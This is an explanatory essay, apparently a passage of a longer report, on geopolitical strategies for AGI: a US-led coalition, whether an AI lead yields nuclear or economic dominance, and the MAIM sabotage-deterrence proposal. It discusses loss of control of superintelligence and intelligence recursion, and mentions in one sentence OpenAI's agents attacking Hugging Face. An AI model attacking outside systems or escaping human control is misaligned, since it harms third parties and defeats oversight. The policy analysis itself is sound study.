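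These aims are hard to combine. If developers in the democracies take a year longer to reach a given level of capability, and China's developers do not slow down, the lead shrinks by a year. A lead of six to nine months would be gone before the year was over. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario, where the lead is 12 to 24 months, taking the extra year or two would use up most or all of it. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei acknowledges that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own.

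The coalition could slow down for longer without losing its lead if Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation, because a slower leader would give them less to copy. But a long delay would still require either a much larger lead or an agreement with China. President Trump opposes any slowdown, arguing that the United States must not lose its advantage.

### Could the coalition control what it built?

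Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the AI-risk advocacy nonprofit Future of Life Institute, had answered Amodei's original essay within days. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argued that the entente strategy was against American interests whatever one thought of China, because in a race to AGI "the only winners will be machines". The winner of an ordinary arms race gets a weapon it can use, but Tegmark called this a suicide race because nobody had published a convincing plan for controlling AGI. He wanted the United States and China to build only "tool AI", meaning systems that developers had shown to be controllable before release, just as makers of aircraft and medicines must show their products are safe.

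Critics replied that a controllable assistant could still help someone write the code for an uncontrollable one. They also pointed out that some people fear permanent dictatorship more than loss of control. The two dangers are connected because human dictators can use AI to rule forever only if humans control the AI.

The disagreement depends on how much racing for a democratic lead would lower the chance of tyranny, and how much it would lower the chance of keeping control of AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a race people have an 80 per cent chance of keeping control, and that lasting tyranny follows in half of those cases. The total chance of disaster is then 60 per cent, with 20 points from loss of control and 40 from tyranny. Suppose also that a democratic lead would cut the chance of tyranny, if people keep control, from one half to one tenth. Racing would then reduce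 the total chance of disaster as long as the chance of keeping control stayed above about 44 per cent. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than tyranny should require a higher chance of control. Tegmark answered that building AGI without a convincing plan for control would be crazy even for someone who thought tyranny was much more likely, and that this was equally true for China.

Anthropic replies, like Aschenbrenner, that a large lead leaves room for caution. It adds that governments in a close race hesitate to regulate, and that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In one American government test using a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This is good evidence about misuse, but it shows little about whether either country could control a superintelligence.

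A lead over China also does not stop American companies from racing one another. They were ahead of China when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei's second step addresses this problem, but by including it he concedes that a national lead does not produce caution by itself. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to be decisive, as Katzke and Futerman did when discussing a national programme.

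### How the coalition looks from Beijing

The coalition would seek military superiority over China, deny it chips and use AI to get round its censors. To China's government, this would look much like an American bid for dominance with more countries taking part. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state takes steps to defend itself, another sees them as aggression and arms in response, and both end up less safe.

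Chinese statements support this reading. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's government opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. After Amodei's September essay, the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, described even his proposal to slow down as an attempt to curb China's AI and "uphold Washington’s monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A party newspaper shows what Beijing wants others to hear, which may differ from what its leaders believe. But when Anthropic gave selected partners a model unusually good at finding software flaws, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

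Taiwan makes the problem worse. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there, so a coalition that wants to secure its supply chain has to secure an island that Beijing claims as its own. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a contest with one winner raises the risk of war between the United States and China, possibly over Taiwan.

Defenders of the coalition can reply that China would compete anyway. It was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the United States restricted exports, so lifting the restrictions would probably not end the rivalry. Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed while the United States is well ahead. The two governments agreed in September to a dialogue on superintelligence, when American companies were ahead, though this does not show that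 the lead persuaded China to agree.

A coalition whose members could hold Washington to its promises would reassure Beijing more than a single state could. Some members have the means, since the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes the chips. *Machines of Loving Grace* and *2028* don't give coalition members this role.

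## Whether an AI lead would let one state dominate

A country could be far ahead in AI and still be unable to make a nuclear-armed rival give up anything it really cared about. Yet Aschenbrenner's national programme and Amodei's coalition both depend on turning a lead in AI into dominance. Trump also assumes that a lead would bring dominance when he writes that whoever wins AI wins.

### Two levels of dominance

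Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its opponents, but a nuclear-armed rival could still destroy it. A state with a strategic monopoly would also have made its rivals' nuclear deterrents ineffective. Only a strategic monopoly is clearly a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

Their examples of subnuclear weapons include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that wreck electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. These might not be enough even against a country without nuclear weapons. The United States had much better weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but those opponents were willing to fight for longer. According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General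 Intelligence*, AGI would certainly make faster decisions than humans and might make better ones, but political and military realities would limit the benefit of both. For example, an army may have to wait for ammunition before it can carry out even a perfect plan.

A state's ability to dominate is much more limited against a nuclear power. Nikita Lalwani, a former technology director on the White House's National Security Council, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, discussed these limits in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. Yet when an issue matters enough to Russia, it can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation or a nuclear accident, which greatly limits what the United States can make it do.

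To end the acute risk period by dominance, the winner would have to stop China and Russia from ever building superintelligence, and both might see that as a matter of survival. With only subnuclear dominance, the winner would need their consent or have to risk nuclear war. To impose its will safely, it would need a strategic monopoly.

### What it would take to cancel a nuclear deterrent

Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a disarming strike would have to destroy almost all of the enemy's missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines, leaving too few weapons for a response that could deter the attacker.

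Silos are the easiest to find because they don't move, though their owner may launch the missiles before the attacking warheads arrive. Mobile launchers can hide in forests and tunnels or among ordinary lorries. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill. Submarines are even harder to find. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI might pinpoint every mobile launcher and make the ocean "transparent", revealing where the submarines are. They also suggest that AI could produce deceptions elaborate enough to leave a government unsure whether it was under attack, and that a missile defence could stop whatever weapons survived.

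All of this would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a rival has 600 nuclear warheads, roughly the Pentagon's estimate for China in 2024. If a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them, 30 are left. If missile defences then stop 80 per cent of those, six get through, each of which could destroy much of a city. To bring the expected number below one, the attacker could destroy 99 per cent of the warheads and intercept 90 per cent of the rest. It would have to do this on the first attempt, without having rehearsed against the real arsenal. *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that China is also building up its arsenal.

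Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing in the law and national security publication Lawfare, think it far from obvious that AGI could do this. Nuclear weapons are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly. AI may greatly improve sensors, but physics limits how much usable information, such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater. Goldstein and Salib do think an attacker might gain access through the systems that transmit launch orders. Lonergan (2025) is more dismissive. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, she sees a great deal of hype about how AI could transform deterrence, especially among technologists, and gives Hendrycks and his co-authors as her example.

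Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues the opposite, that a large enough lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues (2026), all at OpenAI, illustrate how this might happen at sea, though they don't present their scenario as a prediction. They imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

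Faster research can't find a signal that the sea has already absorbed, but it might find another that nobody has thought to look for. Faster research could also help the other side, since a navy with good AI can make its submarines quieter, build decoys and move its missiles more often. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that nuclear weapons would hold off a state with superior AI for a while, giving the weaker state time to make its weapons harder to destroy. Its author doubts that the weaker state could do so fast enough without comparable AI.

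Whether a deterrent survives may therefore depend on how far behind its owner is. A rival a few months behind could probably respond to each new sensor soon after it appeared, but one decades behind might not learn of the sensor until the attack.

### When an early lead grows

A state might also become dominant by getting so rich that no other state could compete. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), examines when this could happen. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a condition in which a leader's early advantages reinforce themselves and the gaps in productivity and income keep widening. In that condition, nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time to matter, unless there is a large outside shock.

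His model has two economies and tracks three main gaps between them: the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and the hardware they have to run it on. Suppose that the leader's initial head start is over and that hardware is plentiful. If q is the gap in quality and d is the gap in deployment, the core of the model in simplified notation is

rate of change of q = −aq + bd

rate of change of d = cq − ed.

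The numbers a and e measure how fast each gap closes by itself, as the follower copies the leader's technology and the leader's markets fill up. For example, at a rate of 0.14 a year, a gap would halve in about five years. The number b measures how much the leader learns from using its AI widely, and c measures how much improvements in its AI widen its use. When all four are positive, the lead grows if bc is greater than ae and fades if bc is smaller.

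Sytsma gives illustrative values for both cases. In his "scaling wall", a and e are both 0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. The lead fades because ae is 0.0625 and bc is 0.005. In his "development flywheel", a and e are both 0.2, while b and c are both 0.9. This makes ae 0.04 and bc 0.81, so the lead grows even though the follower copies the leader's technology quite quickly.

A lead can also grow through an intelligence recursion, in which better AI helps to build better AI. In the model, a is then negative, and the gap in quality widens even if the leader hardly deploys its systems.

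A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first, because it can't run as much AI as it would like. But if the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centres, the shortage then protects its lead, because it can expand faster than the follower, learn more from using its AI, and become richer still.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values. The lead died away in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires its economy to grow roughly 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining runs, the lead reinforced itself but grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer. A longer head start had little effect on whether the lead grew, but it made the largest gaps more common.

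These proportions are not probabilities, because they depend on the range from which Sytsma drew the value of a at random. About five eighths of the values in that range make the gap in quality self-reinforcing, so most runs included a form of recursion from the start. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had this feature. In nearly all the others, the leader reached that gap by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in only two was the flywheel enough by itself. Someone who doubts that AI research will be self-reinforcing should therefore expect economic dominance much less often than the totals suggest.

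Once the leader is five times richer, a follower in the model can also fight back by restricting the leader's chips, supply chains and investment. Even strong restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in only about 12 per cent of cases when the gap in quality reinforced itself, compared with 93 per cent when it did not. Restrictions worked better if they began before the gap reached fivefold. These results depend on the follower still having something to restrict, as the Netherlands does with its chipmaking machines but most countries do not.

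Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that nobody loses control of it. He also stresses that a decisive economic advantage would not by itself let a state coerce anyone. Even with recursion, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, and a nuclear-armed follower would keep its deterrent throughout. If an economy 15 times larger than Russia's gives the United States limited influence over Russia, one 100 times larger might give it more, mainly by paying for sensors and interceptors that could threaten the deterrent.

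### Turning AGI into power

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) takes AGI as given and asks how it would change the balance of power between the United States and China. Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. It would have to be able to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which could prove unworkable in some cases. He lists five ways AGI could shift power, each with limits.

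The first is faster economic growth and greater productive capacity. AI can design a factory much faster than anyone can build one, connect it to the electricity grid and find customers for its products.

The second is influence over the global information environment. A state whose AI systems answer many of the world's questions could shape what people believe. But a rival government can block those systems, as China already blocks many foreign websites, and other countries can choose a different supplier. CNAS wants the United States to offer AGI that is compatible with democracy and leaves other countries free to make their own choices, which suggests it expects them to have some choice.

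The third is new military capabilities, which armed forces have to learn to use. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compares a military that can't assimilate AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. He thinks AI's military impact will depend mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it.

The fourth is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, which could weaken the leader instead of strengthening it. The harm might also spread to its rivals, so they would not necessarily gain.

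The fifth is the political effects of these changes. CNAS recommends programmes to soften AGI's impact on society, because AGI could weaken social cohesion at home and abroad. A government dealing with mass unemployment may have less money and attention for dominating other countries, or it may look for an enemy abroad to unite its citizens.

The last two mechanisms could weaken the first country to build AGI. A lead in AI could therefore threaten the country that has it, which a lead in steel or oil rarely does.

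### What six months would be worth

Suppose a country develops AI that lets it do research at ten times the normal speed, and its rival develops the same AI six months later. In those six months the leader makes five years of ordinary progress. After that both move at the same speed, so the leader stays ahead by five years of ordinary progress. But the rival can now make that much progress in six months, so it is still only six months behind.

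A country doing research at ten times normal speed would need a calendar lead of two or three years to match the twenty- or thirty-year lead that Aschenbrenner saw in the Gulf War. At fifty times normal speed, six months would be enough.

Deployment takes time as well. Suppose both countries need two years to turn a design into weapons that their forces can use. The leader's weapons are still five years more advanced, but it has to wait two years for the first of them, while its rival watches the factories go up and prepares. If the rival has better factories and needs only 18 months, the military lead disappears completely. In general, the lead in weapons actually in service, measured in years of ordinary progress, is

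10 × (0.5 + the rival's deployment time − the leader's deployment time).

Every month by which the leader is slower to deploy therefore costs it ten months of its advantage.

Theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, can have a similar effect. Suppose the rival steals the leader's research AI after one month but none of its results. If the rival has enough chips to run the AI at full speed, it makes 50 months of ordinary progress by the end of the sixth month, while the leader makes 60. The leader is then ten months ahead instead of five years. If the rival has only enough chips to run the AI at half that speed, it makes 25 months of progress and is almost three years behind. The gap then grows by five years every year, so theft would not let a rival that was very short of chips keep up. Either side could try to steal the other's weights, and CNAS recommends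 that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first.

Diminishing returns could make the lead worth much less, because AI might speed up only part of the work. If half of a research project's time goes on laboratory experiments, construction and field trials that can't be hurried, making the other half ten times faster cuts a year's work to 0.55 years. Research as a whole is then only about 1.8 times faster, and a six-month lead is worth about 11 months of ordinary progress.

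Each advance might also matter less than the one before. Suppose the first year of ordinary progress is worth one unit of military power, the second half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on. After six months the leader has made five years of progress, worth 1.94 units, and its rival has made none. Six months later the leader has made ten years of progress and the rival five, but the leader is now only 0.06 units ahead. The leader would have had a few months to use its advantage.

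Averages like these can hide a single discovery that matters far more than the others. If the leader found a reliable way to track submarines in the fifth month, its rival would be in danger even if most of the leader's other advances had little value.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The most recent estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from a few months to most of a year. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, put the gap at two to three months, down from more than a year, but gave no source or method. Anthropic and the speaker at Stanford both estimated a larger gap.

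| Estimate or scenario | American lead in time | Ordinary progress at ten times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| The Cipher Brief | 2–3 months | 20–30 months |
| Speaker at Stanford | 6–9 months | 5–7.5 years |
| Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 | 12–24 months | 10–20 years |

America's allies may be no closer to the AI frontier than China is. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) judged European AI companies to be six to twelve months behind. If research ran at ten times normal speed, that lag could leave them five to ten years behind.

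People usually estimate the gap between American and Chinese models by taking the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests and finding out when an American model first did as well. The estimate depends on which tests they choose and leaves out unreleased models. A Chinese company that has copied an American model's answers may also score well without being able to produce the next advance itself.

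Test scores also don't measure deployment, where China may be ahead. According to The Cipher Brief, more than 100 million people a day use ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, and China installs over half of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. In Sytsma's terms, the United States would then lead in quality and chips and China in deployment, so it would not be obvious which country should count as the leader.

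The United States and China may not be aiming at the same thing. CNAS found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but did not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley. *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Il Quotidiano del Sud's account of the CNAS study, reports that China's fifteenth Five-Year Plan refers only to exploring paths towards AGI, and that the country is investing heavily in AI for robots, which some researchers think could offer another route to general intelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes these different directions to constraints on the industry as well as to government policy. Comparing only the two countries' chatbots could therefore leave observers unprepared for a breakthrough in robotics.

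The worked example depends on how far apart the two countries will be when one first automates AI research, and on how many chips each will have to run the resulting systems. The American lead in chips looks much larger than a few months. One estimate suggests that tighter controls would leave the United States with eleven times as much computing power as China. If so, China could match the best American model and still fall further behind every month.

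## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A country that expects to fall further behind every month has a reason to stop the leader's project before the lead becomes decisive. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a strategy based on this incentive. They argued that states will sabotage any rival's bid for an AI monopoly, that a state expecting sabotage will not make the bid, and that governments should manage the resulting standoff so that it does not lead to war. They called the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and an attack meant to disable a rival's AI project a "maiming attack".

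Hendrycks explained the timing in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said China had nearly caught up with the United States, so a plan to race far ahead and then dictate terms looked less reliable than it had a year earlier. He also wanted a worked-out idea to be available when governments began to take advanced AI seriously. He and his co-authors had considered and rejected leaving developers alone, halting development voluntarily and seeking a national monopoly.

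### Why a rival would interfere

The argument starts from a dilemma summarized in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it could undermine its rivals' security, but if the state loses control, it endangers every state, including its own allies.

A rival has reason to fear both outcomes, so it does not have to work out which will happen. Even Chinese planners who trust American engineers to control their system have to fear what the American government would do with it. Progress in alignment would therefore do little to reassure Beijing, because it would make loss of control less likely but American dominance more likely.

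The danger from a controlled superintelligence depends on the disputed claim that a lead in AI would be decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, base this claim mainly on the leader's ability to invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else, rather than on any particular weapon. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said that anyone who expects superintelligence not to be destabilising must be betting that few important technologies remain to be discovered. That overstates the case, since someone could also expect armies to be slow to turn discoveries into weapons. But even a modest chance of losing its nuclear deterrent to a rival's project might be enough to make a government act, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, for example.

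An intelligence recursion would make the threat sudden. Hendrycks gave Frazier the example of a company with about 200 researchers that gains 100,000 AI researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person. If the company had enough chips to run them all, it would have 50,000 times as much research labour. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion reaching superintelligence months to years after it starts. A rival that noticed the start would have that long to stop the recursion.

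Governments would also have to recognise the danger and be willing to act on it. Hendrycks and Khoja think they would, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it when much less is at stake. They assume that Chinese analysts understand the strategic importance of AI as well as American ones do. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat to sabotage a superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the bid for total dominance, and that the threat of sabotage is self-defence.

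### Why the project would be hard to protect

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can't ignore its rivals' hostility because it can't keep them away from its AI project. The most advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of chips in very large buildings. Satellites can find these buildings, and nobody can reliably defend them against hypersonic missiles. Putting a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and cooling it would be difficult. A rival could also interfere during construction.

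Maiming attacks range from spying and secret sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes such as missile attacks, and a state might use insiders as well as hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax.

A government could order AI companies to improve their security, but Hendrycks told Frazier that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years and make the companies less competitive. A large share of their leading researchers are Chinese nationals, whom Beijing could pressure through relatives in China. A company that dismissed these researchers, or required all employees to have security clearances, would lose much of its workforce.

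If all this is right, a government planning a bid for monopoly has to expect sabotage. Suppose it values success at 100, gives its project an even chance if nobody interferes, and puts the cost at 30. The bid is then worth 50 − 30 = 20. If s is the chance that a rival disables the project first, the bid is worth

50 × (1 − s) − 30,

which is negative once s exceeds 40 per cent. The threat can therefore work without being certain. These invented numbers leave out the government's fear that its rival will win instead, which would make it accept worse odds. For this reason among others, critics including several whom Rendall and colleagues cite doubt that the threat would deter a determined state.

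### A forecast and a policy

MAIM is both a forecast of what states will do and advice about what they should do. Hendrycks and colleagues have stated the forecast more strongly in some places than in others. They wrote that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". In an article published the same week, Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they said only that they expected it to become the default regime. Later that month Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think China was paying attention to the idea yet.

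These statements are compatible if "already" refers to means and motives. In March 2025 the great powers could probably have disabled one another's AI projects, and would have had reason to if one of them had started a recursion. But a threat deters only those who expect someone to carry it out. If Beijing had not yet thought of sabotaging an American project, and Washington had not yet thought of being sabotaged, then neither country was deterring the other, even though both were vulnerable.

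A reader of the Center for AI Safety newsletter passed on a question from the journalist Robert Wright. If superintelligence is as close as some projections suggest, a rational adversary of the United States should be sabotaging American projects now, so why does nobody see it happening? The reader wondered whether adversaries expected to gain more from spying. Adversaries might also have doubted the projections or kept their sabotage secret. The absence of visible attacks gives little support to the claim that the regime already exists, though it doesn't refute the forecast.

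The policy starts from what Hendrycks and Khoja call "unstructured preemption", in which states attack one another's projects whenever they become frightened enough, with no shared understanding of what justifies an attack or how far it will go. They want governments to turn this into deterrence by telling one another what they would not tolerate and how they would respond. The original paper explicitly stops short of advocating attacks. In Time, however, the same writers said that the United States must make clear that any rival project aimed at superintelligence would "provoke retaliation", and must expand its means of cyberattack and surveillance. A government that took this advice would have to prepare seriously for attacks it hoped never to make, as nuclear powers do.

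Someone could accept the forecast but reject the policy, for instance by concluding that a country should protect its data centres as well as it can. Someone could also doubt the forecast because they think governments are slow to see the danger, and still like the policy because they think warning governments would create a useful restraint. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reads the paper mainly as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals from racing to superintelligence.

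The distinction matters most when critics blame MAIM for making war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence risks mistaken or premature attacks, with or without their proposals. This is a good reply if states would attack anyway, but if they would otherwise leave one another's projects alone, a policy of preparing sabotage would create some of the danger it is supposed to manage.

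### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know the steps by which a confrontation could escalate. During the Cold War, strategists drew up escalation ladders so that a government could recognise a limited action as limited. With a similar ladder for AI, a state whose data centre was hit by a cyberattack would know that the attacker was objecting to one project and not starting a general war. Each government would have to know that the other was ready to act, and know that the other knew this. It would also have to expect a fairly rational response, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep large numbers of AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremists.

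For the sake of stability, they also want states to become better at cyber sabotage. A government with only missiles would have to choose between bombing a rival's data centre and letting the project finish, while good cyber tools would give it an option in between. Hendrycks told Frazier that with such tools physical strikes would be "pretty needless". He also wanted the United States to improve its spying, because a government that knows little about a project may attack too early or hit the wrong target.

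Secret sabotage fits awkwardly with known escalation steps, because an attack works as a warning only if the victim suspects it. If engineers mistake the attack for an ordinary technical fault, the attacker delays the project and avoids a diplomatic crisis but warns no one.

A third proposal is to build large data centres far from cities. Nuclear strategists had a similar principle, city avoidance, in which each side would aim at the other's military bases and spare its population. The main concern for AI is the electricity supply, because an attacker might disable a data centre by cutting its power. If the same power station supplied a city, the attack would harm hospitals and homes, and the victim would be much more likely to respond with force. Remote sites reduce this danger, although they may make leaders more willing to approve an attack.

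Hendrycks and his co-authors also ask states not to harden their projects so thoroughly that rivals could no longer disable them. They compare this restraint to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. A data centre that no rival could disable would upset the balance much as a very good missile defence would, because its owner could start a recursion despite rivals' objections. Rivals might therefore attack it before it was finished.

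Partial hardening could be dangerous too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, the most violent option. But leaving projects open to sabotage conflicts directly with Aschenbrenner's plan, which needs very strict security to preserve the American lead, because it may also leave them open to theft.

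The ABM comparison is weak in practice because limits on AI security would be harder to verify. Satellites could see the large radars that a missile defence required, and the treaty limited how many interceptors each side could have. Much of what protects an AI project is ordinary computer security, which companies also need against criminals and terrorists, and an outsider would find it hard to tell when a company had too much. The treaty also did not last, since the United States withdrew in 2002.

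States would also need to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not want anyone to attack a data centre for running chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion as the clearest target, and accept that a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone. Hendrycks told Frazier that an AI able to locate nuclear submarines might lead a superpower to consider sabotage, but that an AI with expert knowledge of virology probably would not. Superpowers have less use for biological weapons than terrorists do, so he expected them to cooperate to keep such a system from terrorists.

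This distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply, because the same chips can serve customers by day and run automated AI researchers at night. A company could also move from AI-assisted research to fully automated research by removing people from one task after another, without any visible change to the building.

Inspection could help with this problem, and Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that AI systems do much of it, though they call the idea speculative. An AI inspector would work inside the data centre, examine the code and the instructions that engineers gave to the machines, and report only whether the site was keeping to agreed limits. The owner could then erase the AI, whereas a human inspector might remember or leak trade secrets. Both sides would still have to check that nobody had tampered with the AI.

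Hendrycks and Khoja cite the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which allowed its members to make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory, as a precedent for such openness. They also mention methods for verifying where chips are. They do not expect governments to adopt these measures for their own sake, but a state that fears sabotage has a reason to admit inspectors, who could show that its data centres are harmless.

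Some of these measures require more cooperation than others. A government can by itself develop cyber tools, build its data centres in remote places, and announce what it would treat as a threat. It has little reason to accept limits on hardening unless its rival accepts them too, and inspection requires detailed agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

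### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the name MAIM largely to allude to mutual assured destruction, and that the two differ in many ways. MAIM would exist alongside nuclear deterrence rather than replace it.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it discourages | A nuclear attack | A bid for an AI monopoly |
| When a state carries out its threat | After the enemy has attacked | Before the rival's project succeeds |
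| What the response destroys | The attacker's cities | The AI project |
| What the deterring state needs | Weapons that survive a surprise attack | Early knowledge of the project and a way to disable it |
| Whether anyone must identify the attacker | Yes, so that the victim can retaliate | No |
| How long it has to last | As long as the weapons exist | Some years, until states have a more stable arrangement |

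The most important difference is timing. Hendrycks and Khoja stressed this in September 2025 in reply to critics who had objected that states could not rely on retaliation or be sure who had sabotaged them. They argued that MAIM is a form of preemption, in which a state disables a project because it sees an imminent threat, rather than waiting to retaliate for an attack. The sabotaged government also doesn't need to know which rival was responsible, only to expect that one of them will stop the project.

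MAIM is therefore mainly deterrence by denial, which makes the threat easier to believe than one of nuclear retaliation. But Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for threats against targets unrelated to AI, which would be deterrence by punishment. They further blur the distinction between denial and punishment by using the word "retaliation" in Time.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) gives governments a more believable threat than nuclear retaliation, but a harder detection problem. Incoming warheads are unmistakable, while recursive self-improvement begins inside a computer. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes MAIM as a modern counterpart to mutual assured destruction and questions whether states could observe one another's progress well enough to sustain it. A government may act too late if it waits for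 proof, or attack a harmless project if it doesn't.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, including air strikes carried out three months before they wrote. Those efforts show that states sometimes act before a threat matures. But Iran continued its programme through years of sabotage, so the case is better evidence that preemption can delay a project than that the threat of preemption will deter one.

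MAIM is also less mutual than its name suggests, because a state can threaten an AI project without having one of its own. Time gives the example of Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of obtaining superintelligence first but would have every reason to stop others from getting it. Sabotaging Russian AI in return would do Russia little harm, so the United States would have to restrain it by making some other threat or offering it a share of the benefits.

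### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

The strategy's other two parts, nonproliferation and competitiveness, deal with threats that MAIM does not address. Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, who are hard to deter because they may not care about their own survival and may have no large data centre to lose. The Center for AI Safety describes three means: tracking advanced chips and preventing smuggling, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into AI systems so that they refuse to help with attacks. Hendrycks thinks that the United States and China could cooperate on this, because neither gains from arming terrorists. Competitiveness covers the ways a state can still try to get ahead, including AI-enabled weapons, a stronger economy, clear laws for AI agents and policies to soften the effects of automation. *On the Rationality of Deterring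 ASI* adds domestic production of high-end chips, so that a crisis over Taiwan would not cut off the supply. Hendrycks told Frazier that many forecasters put the chance of a Chinese invasion this decade at 20 per cent or more. He expected the United States and China to go on competing in robots, drones and chips while deterring each other from building superintelligence. The three parts of the strategy can conflict, since the chips and skills that make a country competitive are also what it would need to start a recursion. Security must also be strong enough to stop a terrorist group from stealing a model, but not so strong that a rival superpower can no longer disable the project.

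## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter a rival

A government planning a bid for AI dominance will hold back for fear of sabotage only if it expects a rival to notice the project, decide to act and succeed. Losing the project must also leave the government worse off than never having started. Within months of MAIM's publication, critics questioned whether each of these conditions would hold. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025, and the argument has continued since, partly through mathematical models.

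In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis uses standard deterrence theory to list the conditions MAIM must meet. There must be a red line that the rival has to cross to do the unwanted thing, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The rival must believe that the state is able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival's leaders must at least partly consider potential gains and losses. Abecassis gives the example of American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but an invasion fleet would be hard to miss. He thinks MAIM's biggest weakness is that it has no comparable red line.

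### Intelligence recursion as a red line

Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, which, as MIRI reports, he thinks rivals could notice and disrupt.

Abecassis objected that this is the last point at which a government could react. A company might have AI agents writing ordinary software one week and designing their own successors the next, and those successors might soon produce a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. If the whole recursion took days or weeks, a foreign government would have only that long to find out, agree on a response and carry it out.

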